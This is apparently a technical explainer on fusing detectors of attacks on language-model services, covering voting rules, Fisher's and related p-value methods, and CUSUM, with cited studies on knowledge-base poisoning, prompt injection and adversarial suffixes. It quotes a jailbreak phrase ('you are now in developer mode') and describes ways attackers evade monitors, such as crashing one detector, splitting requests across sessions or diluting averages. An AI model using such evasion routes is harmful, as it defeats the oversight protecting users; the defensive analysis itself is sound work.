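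An either-detector rule can also look successful in a test that doesn't exercise it. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense for a store of written rules that a language model follows when directing military robots. An attacker with write access adds false rules that resemble many different requests, so the system retrieves them often. One detector flags rules that fall outside the range of the legitimate ones. The other flags rules that are about equally close to all three of the store's categories, since a legitimate rule normally resembles its own category most. The system removes a rule if either detector flags it.

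The combination caught all 24 poisoned rules and flagged none of the 60 legitimate ones. The first detector alone also caught all 24, with one false alarm. OR can't have removed that false alarm, because it never cancels an alarm that one of its detectors has raised. Most likely, the first detector had a different threshold when it was tested alone. The second detector separated the two groups perfectly, so an all-fire rule would also have caught all 24 with no false alarms. Solanki and colleagues fitted the detectors to the same 60 legitimate rules they tested on, so the result is weak evidence of how often the system would remove a new legitimate rule.

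### One detector that fires too often

Under any-fires, the system's false-alarm rate is at least as high as that of its worst member. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Fusion Under Component Failure*. They ran three detectors of AI-generated images, which produce five scores in total, on 1,000 real and 1,000 generated faces. Their maximum rule flags an image if the highest of the five scores exceeds 0.5, which is any-fires with the same threshold for every score.

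The any-fires rule classified 71.9% of images correctly, compared with 94.7% for the best single score and 85.5% for a majority vote. Most of its errors came from one detector, Nonescape, which flagged 396 of the 1,000 real faces as generated. Under this rule, all of those false alarms stood, however strongly the other detectors' scores pointed to a real face.

The result reflects the shared threshold more than the any-fires rule. The maximum rule's AUC was 0.963, close to the majority vote's 0.969, so the highest score still ranked generated images above real ones quite well. But a score of 0.5 from Nonescape didn't mean the same as 0.5 from the other detectors. If each detector had its own threshold, set from p-values, Nonescape would have had no more false alarms than the rest. The absolute accuracies deserve little weight, because Singh and colleagues discovered that the real and generated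 images had different JPEG compression settings, so software could tell them apart from the file header alone.

Three of the five scores come from versions of one detector, AIDE, so a majority vote can raise an alarm even when neither of the other two detectors fires. An operator who wants independent confirmation should count one vote for each distinct method.

Detectors can also fail to return a score. When Singh and colleagues submitted a single-pixel image, four of the five scores were missing. An earlier version of their software had recorded failures as 0, which meant "certainly real". Under all-fire, one such zero prevents an alarm, so an attacker only needs an input that crashes one detector. Under any-fires, the remaining detectors can still raise the alarm. An attacker who tries to fool the detectors rather than crash them also needs to defeat only one under all-fire, but every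 one under any-fires.

### Choosing a rule

The choice depends first on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. In the running example, with 1% thresholds and ten attacks a day, moving from 2-of-5 to any-fires catches about three more attacks a day and adds about 4,800 false alarms. The move is worthwhile only if a missed attack is worse than about 1,500 false alarms. That may well be true for an agent that can transfer money, if a false alarm only triggers a second automatic check. It is unlikely to be true if each alarm takes two minutes of a reviewer's time, because 1,500 alarms would then take 50 hours.

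When an alarm triggers automatic blocking, every false alarm harms a legitimate user, and present detectors may not be good enough for this use. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) tested several prompt-injection detectors on a mixture of benchmarks and found that they caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. It concludes that none of them supports autonomous blocking at a low false-positive rate. The mixture was artificial and chosen to differ from the detectors' usual data, so the figures may be lower than on ordinary traffic. The running example's detectors catch 9.2%, which is within the paper's range.

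A service can use different rules for different responses. With 1% thresholds, the operator in the running example could block a request when three or more detectors fire and send it to a reviewer when exactly two do. The service would wrongly block about one harmless request a day, and the reviewer would read about 97 more, which would take a little over three hours at two minutes each. Blocking and review together would catch only 7% of attack requests.

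Any-fires suits detectors that look for different things, such as a text classifier and a check on tool calls, provided that each has a low false-alarm rate. Voting works better when detectors respond to the same attacks but make independent errors. If the detectors are nearly identical and their thresholds match, the rule hardly matters because they fire together, and the operator may as well keep only the best one.

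Equal votes make sense only for equally good detectors. Kallas describes a weighted alternative, the Chair–Varshney rule, which adds log(d/α) to the total for each detector that fires and log((1 − d)/(1 − α)) for each that doesn't. With natural logarithms, a detector from the running example with a 1% threshold adds 2.22 when it fires and −0.09 when it doesn't. A detector that catches 80% of attacks at the same false-alarm rate would add 4.38 when it fires and −1.60 when it doesn't, so its output counts for more in both cases. This is the best possible rule for independent yes-or-no outputs, but the operator must know each detector's detection probability, which can change whenever attackers change their methods.

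Even a weighted vote uses only whether a score crossed its threshold, so a score of 2.4 counts the same as a 5, and a 2.3 the same as a −1. Kallas cites several studies in which sensor networks performed better when the central unit received the underlying measurements instead of yes-or-no decisions, though this meant sending more data. Detectors that already run on the same service can send a number instead of a yes or no with almost no overhead.

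## Fusing detectors within one request with Fisher's method

Fisher's method keeps the information that a vote discards. It merges the p-values of all the detectors into one number, and the operator sets a single threshold on that number. The statistician Ronald Fisher described it in his textbook *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, and researchers mostly use it to pool the results of separate studies. For K detectors the Fisher statistic is

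T = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln p_K)

A low p-value has a large negative logarithm, so T rises as the request becomes more suspicious.

### From uniform p-values to a chi-squared total

On harmless traffic, a p-value is uniform between 0 and 1. The quantity −2 ln p exceeds x exactly when p is below e^(−x/2), which happens with probability e^(−x/2) because p is uniform. So −2 ln p has an exponential distribution with mean 2, which is the same as a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom.

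A chi-squared variable with m degrees of freedom is a sum of m squared, independent standard normal variables. Adding K independent variables with 2 degrees of freedom each therefore gives one with 2K. On harmless requests T has mean 2K and variance 4K, and the probability that it reaches a value t is

e^(−t/2) × Σ (t/2)^j / j!, summed from j = 0 to K − 1

This probability is a p-value for the whole request. With five detectors, T averages 10 on harmless requests and exceeds 23.2 on 1% of them, so a threshold of 23.2 gives a 1% false-alarm rate.

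Ranking requests by T is the same as ranking them by the product of their p-values. Salahub and Oldford note in *Balancing central and marginal rejection when combining independent significance tests* (2023) that the logarithms began as a computational trick for finding the distribution of that product. The product has to be compared with that distribution to give a p-value. For example, five p-values of 0.5 have a product of 0.03, but 73% of harmless requests have a product at least that low.

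### A request that no single detector flags

Suppose the five detectors in the running example score a request as follows.

| Detector | Score | p-value | −2 ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.75 | 0.04 | 6.44 |
| B | 1.55 | 0.06 | 5.63 |
| C | 1.41 | 0.08 | 5.05 |
| D | 1.23 | 0.11 | 4.41 |
| E | 1.04 | 0.15 | 3.79 |
| Total | | | 25.3 |

No p-value is below 0.01, so no detector fires at its 1% threshold, and no voting rule based on those thresholds raises an alarm. Fisher's method does raise an alarm, because the total of 25.3 is above its threshold of 23.2. Only about one harmless request in 210 has a total this high.

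Votes with looser thresholds can also catch this request. With every rule set to a 1% false-alarm rate, 3-of-5, 4-of-5 and all-fire raise an alarm, but any-fires and 2-of-5 do not. Fisher's method has the advantage of also using each score's distance from the threshold. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the 4-of-5 rule counts a vote for each p-value below 0.222. It raises an alarm on a request with p-values of 0.21, 0.21, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.9, although 24% of harmless requests reach that request's Fisher total of 12.7. It raises no alarm on a request with p-values of 0.0001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.3 and 0.5, because only three are below 0.222. That request's Fisher total is 37.4, which about one harmless request in 20,000 reaches.

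Fisher's method loses this advantage if the detectors report only whether they fired. A detector that flags 1% of harmless requests gives a p-value of 0.01 when it fires and 1 when it doesn't, so it adds either 9.2 or 0 to Fisher's statistic. Two firings add 18.4 and three add 27.6, so at least three of the five detectors must fire to pass the threshold of 23.2. The false-alarm rate is then 0.001% instead of the intended 1%, and the rule catches less than 1% of the running example's attacks.

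### The smallest p-value, the largest, and the sum of scores

Two of the alternatives to Fisher's method are the alarm rules of the previous section in another form. Tippett's method raises an alarm if the smallest p-value is at most 1 − (1 − α)^(1/K), where α is now the false-alarm rate for the whole system. This is the any-fires rule with corrected thresholds. The largest-p rule raises an alarm if the largest p-value is at most α^(1/K), which is the all-fire rule. Voting rules lie between these two. *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2007) lists a generalisation by Wilkinson that uses the k-th smallest p-value, which is the k-of-n rule.

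Stouffer's method turns each p-value back into a normal score z, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. It then adds the z-scores and divides the sum by √K. On harmless requests, the result is a standard normal variable. In the running example, each z-score is the detector's own score, and the rule raises an alarm when the five scores sum to more than 5.2.

According to the *Annotated Bibliography*, large differences between methods typically come from how they rank two similar p-values against one high and one low. Suppose two detectors give p-values of 0.05 and 0.05 for one request, and 0.005 and 0.5 for another. The products are equal, so Fisher's method gives both requests a combined p-value of 0.017. Stouffer's method gives 0.010 for the first request and 0.034 for the second, making the first more suspicious. Tippett's method gives 0.098 for the first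 and 0.010 for the second, making the second more suspicious.

Salahub and Oldford describe this preference with two numbers. The central rejection level is the largest p-value that all the detectors can share while the rule still raises an alarm. The marginal rejection level is the largest p-value that still raises an alarm when only one detector provides evidence. They prove that the central level is never below the marginal level, and they use the gap between them to measure how strongly a rule favours spread evidence. The table gives a version of both levels for five detectors at a 1% false-alarm rate, with the other four p-values set to 0.5 in the one-detector case. The last two columns show detection rates for the two attacks in the previous section.

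| Rule | Alarm if all five p-values are at most | Alarm if one p-value is at most (others 0.5) | Caught if all five scores rise by 1 | Caught if one score rises by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest p (Tippett) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 14% | 55% |
| Fisher | 0.098 | 0.00015 | 41% | 40% |
| Stouffer | 0.149 | 0.0000001 | 46% | 16% |
| Largest p | 0.398 | never | 27% | 2.5% |

Fisher's method is the only rule that does well in both of the last two columns, though it isn't the best in either. It also catches more of the spread attacks than any voting rule, the best of which, 4-of-5, catches 32.5%.

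Stouffer's method has a further weakness if attackers can push a detector's score down as well as keep it from rising. Suppose four detectors score 2 and the attacker has found wording that lowers the fifth score to −3, which looks unusually innocent. The scores sum to 5, just short of the 5.2 that Stouffer's method requires. Under Fisher's method, a detector can't contribute less than zero, so the low score doesn't offset the others. The four suspicious scores contribute 30.3, well above the threshold.

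### Why no combination is best against every attack

Birnbaum (1954), in *Combining Independent Tests of Significance*, showed that no single method of combination is optimal in general. The two attacks above illustrate why. The best rule against a fully specified attack ranks requests by their likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed scores under the attack divided by their probability on harmless traffic. If all five scores rise by 1, this ratio is exp(s₁ + ... + s₅ − 2.5), where s₁ to s₅ are the scores. It depends only on their sum, so Stouffer's method is the best rule for the running example, and no other rule can catch more than 46% of its attacks at this false-alarm rate. If one unknown detector's score rises by 3, the ratio is the average of exp(3s − 4.5) over the five scores, and the highest score dominates it. The two ratios rank requests differently, so no single rule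 can be best against both attacks.

*Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (Heard and Rubin-Delanchy, 2017) reports Birnbaum's proof that any combination method is optimal against some alternative hypothesis, provided that lowering a p-value never makes the request look less suspicious. All the rules in the table meet this condition, so the result doesn't rule any of them out.

More combining methods can be ruled out when a narrower set of possible attacks is considered. Statisticians call a method inadmissible if another does at least as well against every alternative under consideration and better against some. Marden (1985), in *Combining Independent One-Sided Noncentral t*, found that Tippett's, Fisher's and Stouffer's methods are all admissible when the test statistics are normal. With t statistics, which have heavier tails because they use an estimated standard deviation,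 only Tippett's of the three remains admissible. Admissibility is a low standard, however, and is a poor guide to which method catches the most attacks in practice. Owen (2009), in *Karl Pearson's meta-analysis revisited*, also found that researchers had wrongly considered Pearson's method inadmissible for over fifty years because Birnbaum had analysed a different method from the one Pearson proposed.

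Heard and Rubin-Delanchy worked out which alternative hypothesis suits each method of combining p-values. Fisher's method is optimal when the p-values of attack requests have a density proportional to p^(a − 1), with a between 0 and 1, which rises steeply as p approaches zero. This happens when a detector measures a positive quantity that is exponentially distributed, with a larger mean on attacks than on harmless requests. For example, if a detector measures the length x of the encoded text in a prompt and harmless lengths are exponential with mean m, then p = e^(−x/m) and −2 ln p = 2x/m. Fisher's statistic is then twice the sum of the detectors' measurements, each divided by its mean on harmless requests.

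Their rule of thumb follows from such cases:

- Fisher's method for positive measurements that are larger under the alternative
- the method usually credited to Pearson, which adds up the logarithms of 1 − p, for positive measurements that are smaller
- Stouffer's method, or a close relative that adds up ln(p/(1 − p)), for roughly normal scores

They tested this on up to 100 p-values from a type of test whose exact optimum is unknown. Fisher's method did best when the attack-like cases had larger statistics than expected, but it did poorly when the statistics were smaller, where Pearson's method did clearly better.

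They consider Tippett's method "very difficult to justify in practice". It is exactly optimal only under an odd kind of dependence, where the other detectors' scores are ordinary except that they are never more suspicious than the score of the detector that responds to the attack. Exact optimality is a strict standard, though. In the running example, Tippett's method isn't exactly optimal for an attack that raises one detector's score, but it still does better than Fisher's.

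Salahub and Oldford found in simulations that Fisher's method did relatively well when a few tests gave strong evidence and less well when many gave weak evidence, but they were comparing it with methods that give more weight to high p-values. Compared with Tippett's method, it looks better suited to spread evidence, which fits its usual reputation as a method for gathering weak evidence. Salahub and Oldford also propose a family of rules that convert each p-value to a chi-squared value with κ degrees of freedom instead of 2. The operator can set κ low to favour concentrated evidence or high to favour spread evidence. In their simulations, this family came close to the best possible rule when κ suited the alternative, and its performance dropped less than that rule's when the assumptions were wrong.

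### Weighted versions

The operator can weight scores as well as votes. Stouffer's weighted method multiplies each z-score by a weight, adds the results and divides by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If the scores are normally distributed, the best weight for each detector is proportional to how much an attack raises its score.

Suppose an attack raises one detector's score by 2 and the other four by 0.5 each. Stouffer's method without weights catches 30% of these requests at a 1% false-alarm rate. Giving the first detector a weight of 2 and the others 0.5 raises this to 46%. But if attackers evade the first detector and their requests raise the other four scores by 1 each, the weighted rule catches under 8%, while the unweighted rule still catches 30%.

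Fisher's method also has a weighted form, which multiplies each logarithm by a weight. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy point out that the total then no longer has a convenient distribution on harmless traffic, though it is roughly normal when there are many detectors of similar weight. With only five detectors, the operator can compute the weighted total for each request in the calibration set and use the 99th percentile as the threshold. Salahub and Oldford mention Lancaster's solution, which converts each p-value to a chi-squared value whose degrees of freedom serve as its weight, so that the total is exactly chi-squared.

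### One strong signal among many detectors

Adding detectors that don't respond to an attack makes Fisher's method less likely to detect it. With five detectors, a single p-value of 0.000001 adds 27.6 to T, which exceeds the 1% threshold of 23.2 regardless of the other four p-values. With 50 detectors, T has 100 degrees of freedom and the 1% threshold is 135.8. The same p-value still adds 27.6, and the 49 ordinary ones add 98 on average, so the expected total is about 126. Chance variation in the 49 pushes the total over the threshold only 23% of the time.

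With 50 detectors, Tippett's method raises an alarm if any p-value is at most 0.0002, so a p-value of 0.000001 always triggers it. The noise in the other 49 detectors affects Tippett's method only through the stricter threshold, but it adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 14 to Fisher's total. With one p-value of 0.000001 and only noise in the other detectors, the expected Fisher total falls below Fisher's threshold once there are about 24 detectors.

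Fisher's method is more sensitive than Tippett's when the evidence is spread out. Fifty p-values of 0.25 give a Fisher total of 138.6, which raises an alarm even though none of them is notable alone. Tippett's method would not raise an alarm on the same p-values.

An operator who expects both kinds of attack can run both methods, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Together they raise false alarms on at most 1% of harmless requests, because the combined rate can't exceed the sum of the two rates. The 50-detector request above still triggers an alarm, since Tippett's threshold only tightens to about 0.0001.

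### Results with language models and images

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (*You've Changed*, 2025) used Fisher's method to detect when a provider has silently replaced the language model behind an API. They had two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and its successor gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. They then mixed the texts into collections that differed only in the share written by each model. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, gave a p-value for each feature of the text. The researchers used Fisher's method to combine three of these, for word count, sentiment and variety of vocabulary, and reported a change if the combined p-value was below 5%.

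With 11,000 texts per collection, Fisher's method detected every change that affected 4% of the texts and none that affected 3%. With 22,000 texts, it detected every change that affected 3% and none that affected 2%. An any-fires rule with corrected thresholds over all the features did exactly as well. Word count alone did better than either, detecting 97% of the changes that affected 3% of the texts in the smaller collections and 84% of those that affected 2% in the larger ones.

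The loss is probably a small case of dilution. A word-count p-value just under 0.05 triggers an alarm by itself, but it contributes only 6.0 towards the Fisher threshold of 12.6 for three tests. If the change doesn't affect the other two features, they together contribute 4 on average, so word count would need a p-value of about 0.014. Dima and colleagues knew which feature was best only because they had tested them all on known changes. Without that knowledge, an operator might have chosen a feature such as the proportion of long words, which detected none of these changes even at 10%. The experiment also combined evidence about thousands of texts at once, so it provides little evidence about detecting a single attack request.

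An earlier experiment comes closer to that task, though it used images. In *Combine and Conquer*, Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) combined 14 detectors of out-of-distribution images, meaning images unlike a classifier's training data. They used a set of ordinary images to convert each score to a p-value, then tested the combinations on eight collections of unfamiliar images. They also tested images in batches of three.

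| Method | Mean AUC, single images | AUC, batches of three |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.898 | 0.957 |
| Stouffer | 0.896 | 0.955 |
| Smallest p (Tippett) | 0.885 | 0.815 |
| Largest p | 0.865 | 0.774 |
| Best single detector (MaxCos) | 0.884 | 0.955 |

The batch figures are for one collection. Fisher's and Stouffer's methods have results too similar to show which is better, and the gain over the best single detector is only 1.4 points on single images and almost nothing on batches. Consistency across collections is a better reason to combine detectors. MaxCos had an AUC of 0.984 on images of textures but only 0.696 on the hardest collection, where several other detectors did much better. Fisher's method ranked among the top four methods on every collection.

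Most of this benefit came from combining scores rather than from Fisher's method in particular. Dadalto and colleagues also tried a plain average of standardised scores, without p-values, and got an AUC of 0.893. The best subset of four detectors reached 0.914, but they found it by trying every subset on the test data, which an operator facing unknown attacks can't do. Removing the worst detector did not always help. AUC also doesn't measure how many unfamiliar images each method would catch at a 1% false-alarm rate. The paper corrects for correlation between the detectors, but this changes only the threshold and not the ranking of the images, so it doesn't affect the AUC.

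### The limit set by the calibration set

Fisher's method can give great weight to one extreme score only if the calibration set is large enough to show how extreme the score is. With n calibration examples, no p-value can be below 1/(n + 1), so no detector can contribute more than 2 ln(n + 1) to the total. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (Vejling, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) uses a p-value formula with the same lower limit.

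| Calibration examples | Smallest p-value | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 13.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 18.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 23.0 |

With 1,000 calibration examples and five detectors, a detector that gives its lowest possible p-value contributes 13.8 to Fisher's statistic, and the other four must contribute the remaining 9.4 needed for an alarm. If those four don't respond to the attack, they reach 9.4 by chance 31% of the time. Fisher's method would then miss about seven in ten such attacks, even if the fifth detector always gives its lowest p-value. For one detector to raise the alarm alone, the operator would need about 110,000 calibration examples. Tippett's method needs only about 500, because its p-value threshold for five detectors is 0.002.

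The cap hardly matters when the evidence is spread across detectors. In the request worked through above, the largest contribution was 6.4, which is possible with 25 examples. Tippett's method has the same problem when there are many detectors. Its p-value threshold for 50 detectors is 0.0002, so it can never raise an alarm with 1,000 examples, and the operator would need about 5,000.

The operator can remove the cap by fitting a curve to the upper tail of the harmless scores and reading smaller p-values from it. Those p-values depend on the shape of the curve in a region where the calibration set has no examples. If the real tail is heavier than the curve, some harmless requests get p-values that are far too small. Because Fisher's method sums the logarithms of the p-values, one such error can push a harmless request over the threshold.

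## Accumulating evidence across requests with CUSUM

Fisher's method scores each request separately, so an attacker whose requests all stay just below its threshold can continue indefinitely. CUSUM (cumulative sum) adds up the evidence from an entity's successive requests. Ewan Page introduced it in 1954, and factories still use it to detect small shifts in a production process. It needs only one number per request, so a single detector is enough to illustrate it.

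### Page's recursion

Let x_t be the detector's score for the entity's t-th request. The running total starts at S_0 = 0, and each request updates it by the rule

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

The operator raises an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold h. At every step, the rule subtracts a constant k, called the allowance. The table shows ten requests with k = 0.5 and h = 5. The first three are harmless, and the attack begins with the fourth.

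| Request | Score | Score minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 5.9 (alarm) |

No score reaches the 1% threshold of 2.326, so a rule that tests each request alone would raise no alarm. CUSUM raises an alarm on the seventh attack request. It also estimates that the attack began just after the total was last at zero.

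The allowance makes the total drift down on harmless traffic. In the running example, with k = 0.5, the total tends to fall by 0.5 per harmless request and rise by 0.5 per attack request.

The reset at zero stops an entity from building up a negative total that would offset later attack requests. Without it, 100 harmless requests would take the total to about −50, and an attacker could then send about 110 attack requests before it reached 5. *Practical Properties of the CUSUM Process* (Baron and Malov, 2025) gives an equivalent definition: the CUSUM is the largest sum of x − k over any run of requests that ends with the latest one. The rule in effect tries every possible starting point for the attack and keeps the one with the largest sum. In the table, requests 4 to 10 sum to 5.9, and including the three harmless ones would reduce this to 5.0.

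With an allowance of k = 0.5, CUSUM adds x − 0.5 for each score x. This is the log-likelihood ratio between an attack score from N(1,1) and a harmless score from N(0,1). A total of 5 therefore means the scores since the last reset are e^5, or about 148, times as probable under an attack as under harmless traffic. For an attack that raises scores by δ, the log-likelihood ratio is δ(x − δ/2), so k should be half the expected shift.

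### Setting the allowance and the threshold

The average run length of a CUSUM has no simple exact formula. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use an approximation by David Siegmund for normally distributed scores:

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

Here b = h + 1.166, and Δ is the mean score minus the allowance. If Δ is zero, the formula becomes b². With k = 0.5 and h = 5, b is 6.166. For harmless traffic, Δ = −0.5 and the formula gives about 940 requests between false alarms, or about 107 false alarms in the service's 100,000 daily requests. For an attack, Δ = 0.5 and the formula gives a delay of 10.3 requests.

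A rule that tests each request separately needs a threshold of 3.07 for the same run length. The table compares the two rules for attacks of different strengths. Siegmund's formula gives values that are slightly too low for strong attacks, so the CUSUM figures for shifts of 2 or more come from direct calculation.

| Rise in mean score | CUSUM: mean delay | Single-request threshold: mean delay |
|---|---|---|
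| 0.5 | 38 requests | 197 requests |
| 1 | 10 | 52 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

CUSUM is five times as fast as the single-request rule against the running example's attack, but it has no advantage once the shift reaches 3. One request must score 5.5 to set off CUSUM by itself, but only 3.07 to set off the single-request rule. An operator who expects both weak and strong attacks can run both rules, each with twice the run length to keep their combined false alarms at about the same level. This raises the CUSUM threshold to 5.7 and the single-request threshold to 3.27. On average, the pair needs fewer than 12 requests to detect a shift of 1 and at most about 1.3 to detect a shift of 4.

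With CUSUM, lengthening the average run between false alarms adds little detection delay. Raising h from 5 to 7.3 makes false alarms ten times rarer and increases the delay for a shift of 1 from 10.3 to 14.9 requests. With a single-request threshold, the same reduction in false alarms increases the delay from 52 to 291 requests.

The allowance determines which attacks the rule finds fastest. Suppose it is halved to 0.25 and h is raised to 8.5 to keep the run length at 940. The delay then falls from 38 requests to 31 for a shift of 0.5, and rises from 10 to 12 for a shift of 1. A somewhat wrong allowance therefore does limited harm. An allowance above the attack's mean score is worse, because the total drifts down during the attack and reaches the threshold only by chance.

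### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, asked which rule has the shortest delay among all rules with an average run length of at least γ. He measured the worst-case delay, where the attack starts at the least favourable moment and follows the least favourable earlier scores. For CUSUM, this happens when the attack starts with the total at zero, as the delays above assume. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), Lorden proved the first optimality theorem for this worst-case problem, showing that CUSUM's delay becomes the shortest possible, to a first approximation, as γ grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, then proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal even when γ is not large.

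Both results depend on strong assumptions. As *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* notes, Moustakides assumed that the observations are independent, with one distribution before the change and another after it. The rule must also sum the true log-likelihood ratio, so the operator has to know the distributions of both harmless and attack scores. In the running example, CUSUM with k = 0.5 is optimal only against a shift of 1. The theorem does not cover an attacker who varies the strength of the requests or who stops and starts.

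Lorden's theory also gives an estimate of the shortest achievable delay, which Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, states as ln γ / D, where D is the mean log-likelihood ratio per attack observation. D is 0.5 in the running example, so making false alarms ten times rarer should add ln 10 / 0.5 = 4.6 requests to the delay, which matches the increase from 10.3 to 14.9 above. The formula is accurate only for long run lengths. For γ = 100 it gives 9.2 requests, but a CUSUM with h = 2.84 has that run length and a delay of only about 6, so the formula is not a strict minimum at short run lengths.

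If the operator adds up something other than the log-likelihood ratio, a smaller number replaces D, and Itkin proves that the delay grows in proportion. If the running example's detector reports only whether it fired, with a 1% threshold, each attack request provides 0.13 units of evidence instead of 0.5, so detection takes about four times as long. A threshold of 0.8, which a fifth of harmless requests exceed, would be poor for raising alarms directly, but it makes the delay only about 1.6 times as long as with full scores.

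### Windows and averages

The simplest alternative to CUSUM is to add up an entity's last w scores. With w = 10, a threshold of about 8.8 gives a run length of roughly 940, and the rule detects a shift of 1 about as fast as CUSUM. But a fixed-length window suits only some attacks. A shift of 0.5 raises the ten-request sum by only 5 on average, so however long the attack continues, the sum reaches 8.8 only when random variation adds the remaining 3.8.

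An exponentially weighted average avoids the abrupt cutoff of a window. At each request, it might keep 90% of its old value and add 10% of the new score. With a threshold of about 0.64, it also has a run length near 940 and a delay of about 10 requests for a shift of 1. Its main weakness is that it can fall below zero. If it is at −0.4 when the attack begins, the delay rises to about 13 requests.

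A plain average over the entity's whole history is much worse, because long harmless stretches dilute the attack. After 500 harmless requests, an attacker can send about 70 attack requests before the average rises three standard errors above zero. After 5,000 harmless requests, the number is over 200. An attacker could exploit this by using an account normally for a few months first. CUSUM needs about ten requests in either case.

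Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, raises another objection to averages. His software sits between an application and a language model and searches each turn of a conversation for suspicious phrases. A phrase such as "you are now in developer mode" gives the turn a score of 0.5, and the software blocks a conversation that scores 0.7. If every turn scores 0.5, any weighted average of the turns is also 0.5, so twenty suspicious turns score the same as one. The average fails here because the threshold is higher than the score of a typical attack turn. The exponentially weighted average in the running example works because its threshold of 0.64 lies between the harmless mean of 0 and the attack mean of 1.

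Corll's own formula starts with the highest turn score and adds 0.45 times the share of turns that match a pattern, so a conversation whose four turns all match at 0.5 scores 0.95. It also gives bonuses for matches in several categories, steadily rising scores and near-repetitions of the same message. On 588 attack conversations and 10,066 harmless ones, it caught 90.8% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1.20% per conversation. Corll assembled nearly all the attacks from sentences that fit the categories his patterns cover, which makes the test easier. The formula caught no attacks in two outside collections, including one of gradual attacks in innocuous language.

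Using the share of matching turns brings back the dilution problem. If no bonus applies, four matching turns followed by six harmless ones give a share of 40% and a score of 0.68, just under the threshold. The formula isn't a CUSUM. Corll cites CUSUM only as an analogy and doesn't test which of the two would do better on the same patterns.

### Old evidence and the choice of entity

CUSUM's total changes only when a request arrives, so it doesn't fall while an account is inactive. An account that stopped at a total of 4.5 and returned a month later would set off an alarm if its next request scored at least 1, as one in six harmless requests does. The operator can prevent this by counting only runs of requests that began within the last day, or within the last w requests. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) studies a rule of this type.

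A window also limits memory and computation for versions of CUSUM that estimate the attack's strength from the scores, since they must return to old scores each time the estimate changes. The plain recursion doesn't need a window for this, because it stores only one number per entity.

But the operator loses any evidence older than the window. Ten requests with a shift of 1 add 5 to the total on average, so a window of ten requests would leave hardly any margin over the threshold h = 5, while a window of thirty leaves plenty. With a one-day window, an attacker could send six attack requests a day, which add about 3 to the total, and usually stay below the threshold. Without the window, the total would typically reach 5 on the second day.

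The choice of entity matters just as much, because CUSUM only accumulates evidence across requests that count towards the same total. Suppose an attacker sends 30 attack requests from one account. If the operator keeps one total for the account, CUSUM almost always raises an alarm. If the operator keeps a separate total for each session and the attacker opens ten sessions of three requests, each session has about a 2% chance of raising an alarm, and the whole attack has about a 20% chance of raising at least one.

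An entity can also be too large. If a company's employees all share one account and one request in twenty is an attack, the average score is only 0.05, so the total tends to fall by 0.45 per request, almost as fast as on harmless traffic. Keeping separate totals for each session and each account would cover both situations, but it would add false alarms, just as extra detectors do.

### Tests on language models

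In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) applied CUSUM to the tokens of a single prompt to find adversarial suffixes. These are strings that an algorithm adds to a harmful request to make the model comply. Newer algorithms keep them fluent, so perplexity over the whole prompt no longer reveals them. The detector, CPD Online, measures the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's next-token predictions. It standardises these values against the operator's fixed system prompt and adds them up with an allowance of 0.

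CPD Online was tested on six open models, each with 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts of similar perplexity. The measure was F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are genuine. CPD Online scored between 0.77 and 0.85, and the best windowed perplexity test for each model scored between 0.74 and 0.83. CPD Online's gain over the windowed test ranged from 0.08 on LLaMA-2-7B to almost nothing on Vicuna-7B.

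Another of their comparisons shows more clearly what accumulation adds, because it keeps the signal the same. On LLaMA-2-7B, CUSUM applied to the improbability of each token, the quantity behind perplexity, had an F1 of 0.874, while the best window on that signal had 0.737. CUSUM on entropy had 0.818, so the older signal was better, and most of the advantage over windowed perplexity came from accumulation.

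The detector can also indicate where a suffix begins, from the last time its total was at zero. On LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% of the prompts that set it off were attacks with alarms only inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for windows. The other 20.4% were harmless prompts. Together with the F1 score, this implies that roughly one harmless prompt in five raised an alarm, far too many for automatic blocking. Alshaalan and Rodrigues instead suggest using the detector to decide which prompts to send to a slower safety classifier. In a simulated stream of mostly harmless prompts, this cut calls to one classifier by up to 42% and kept its F1 about the same.

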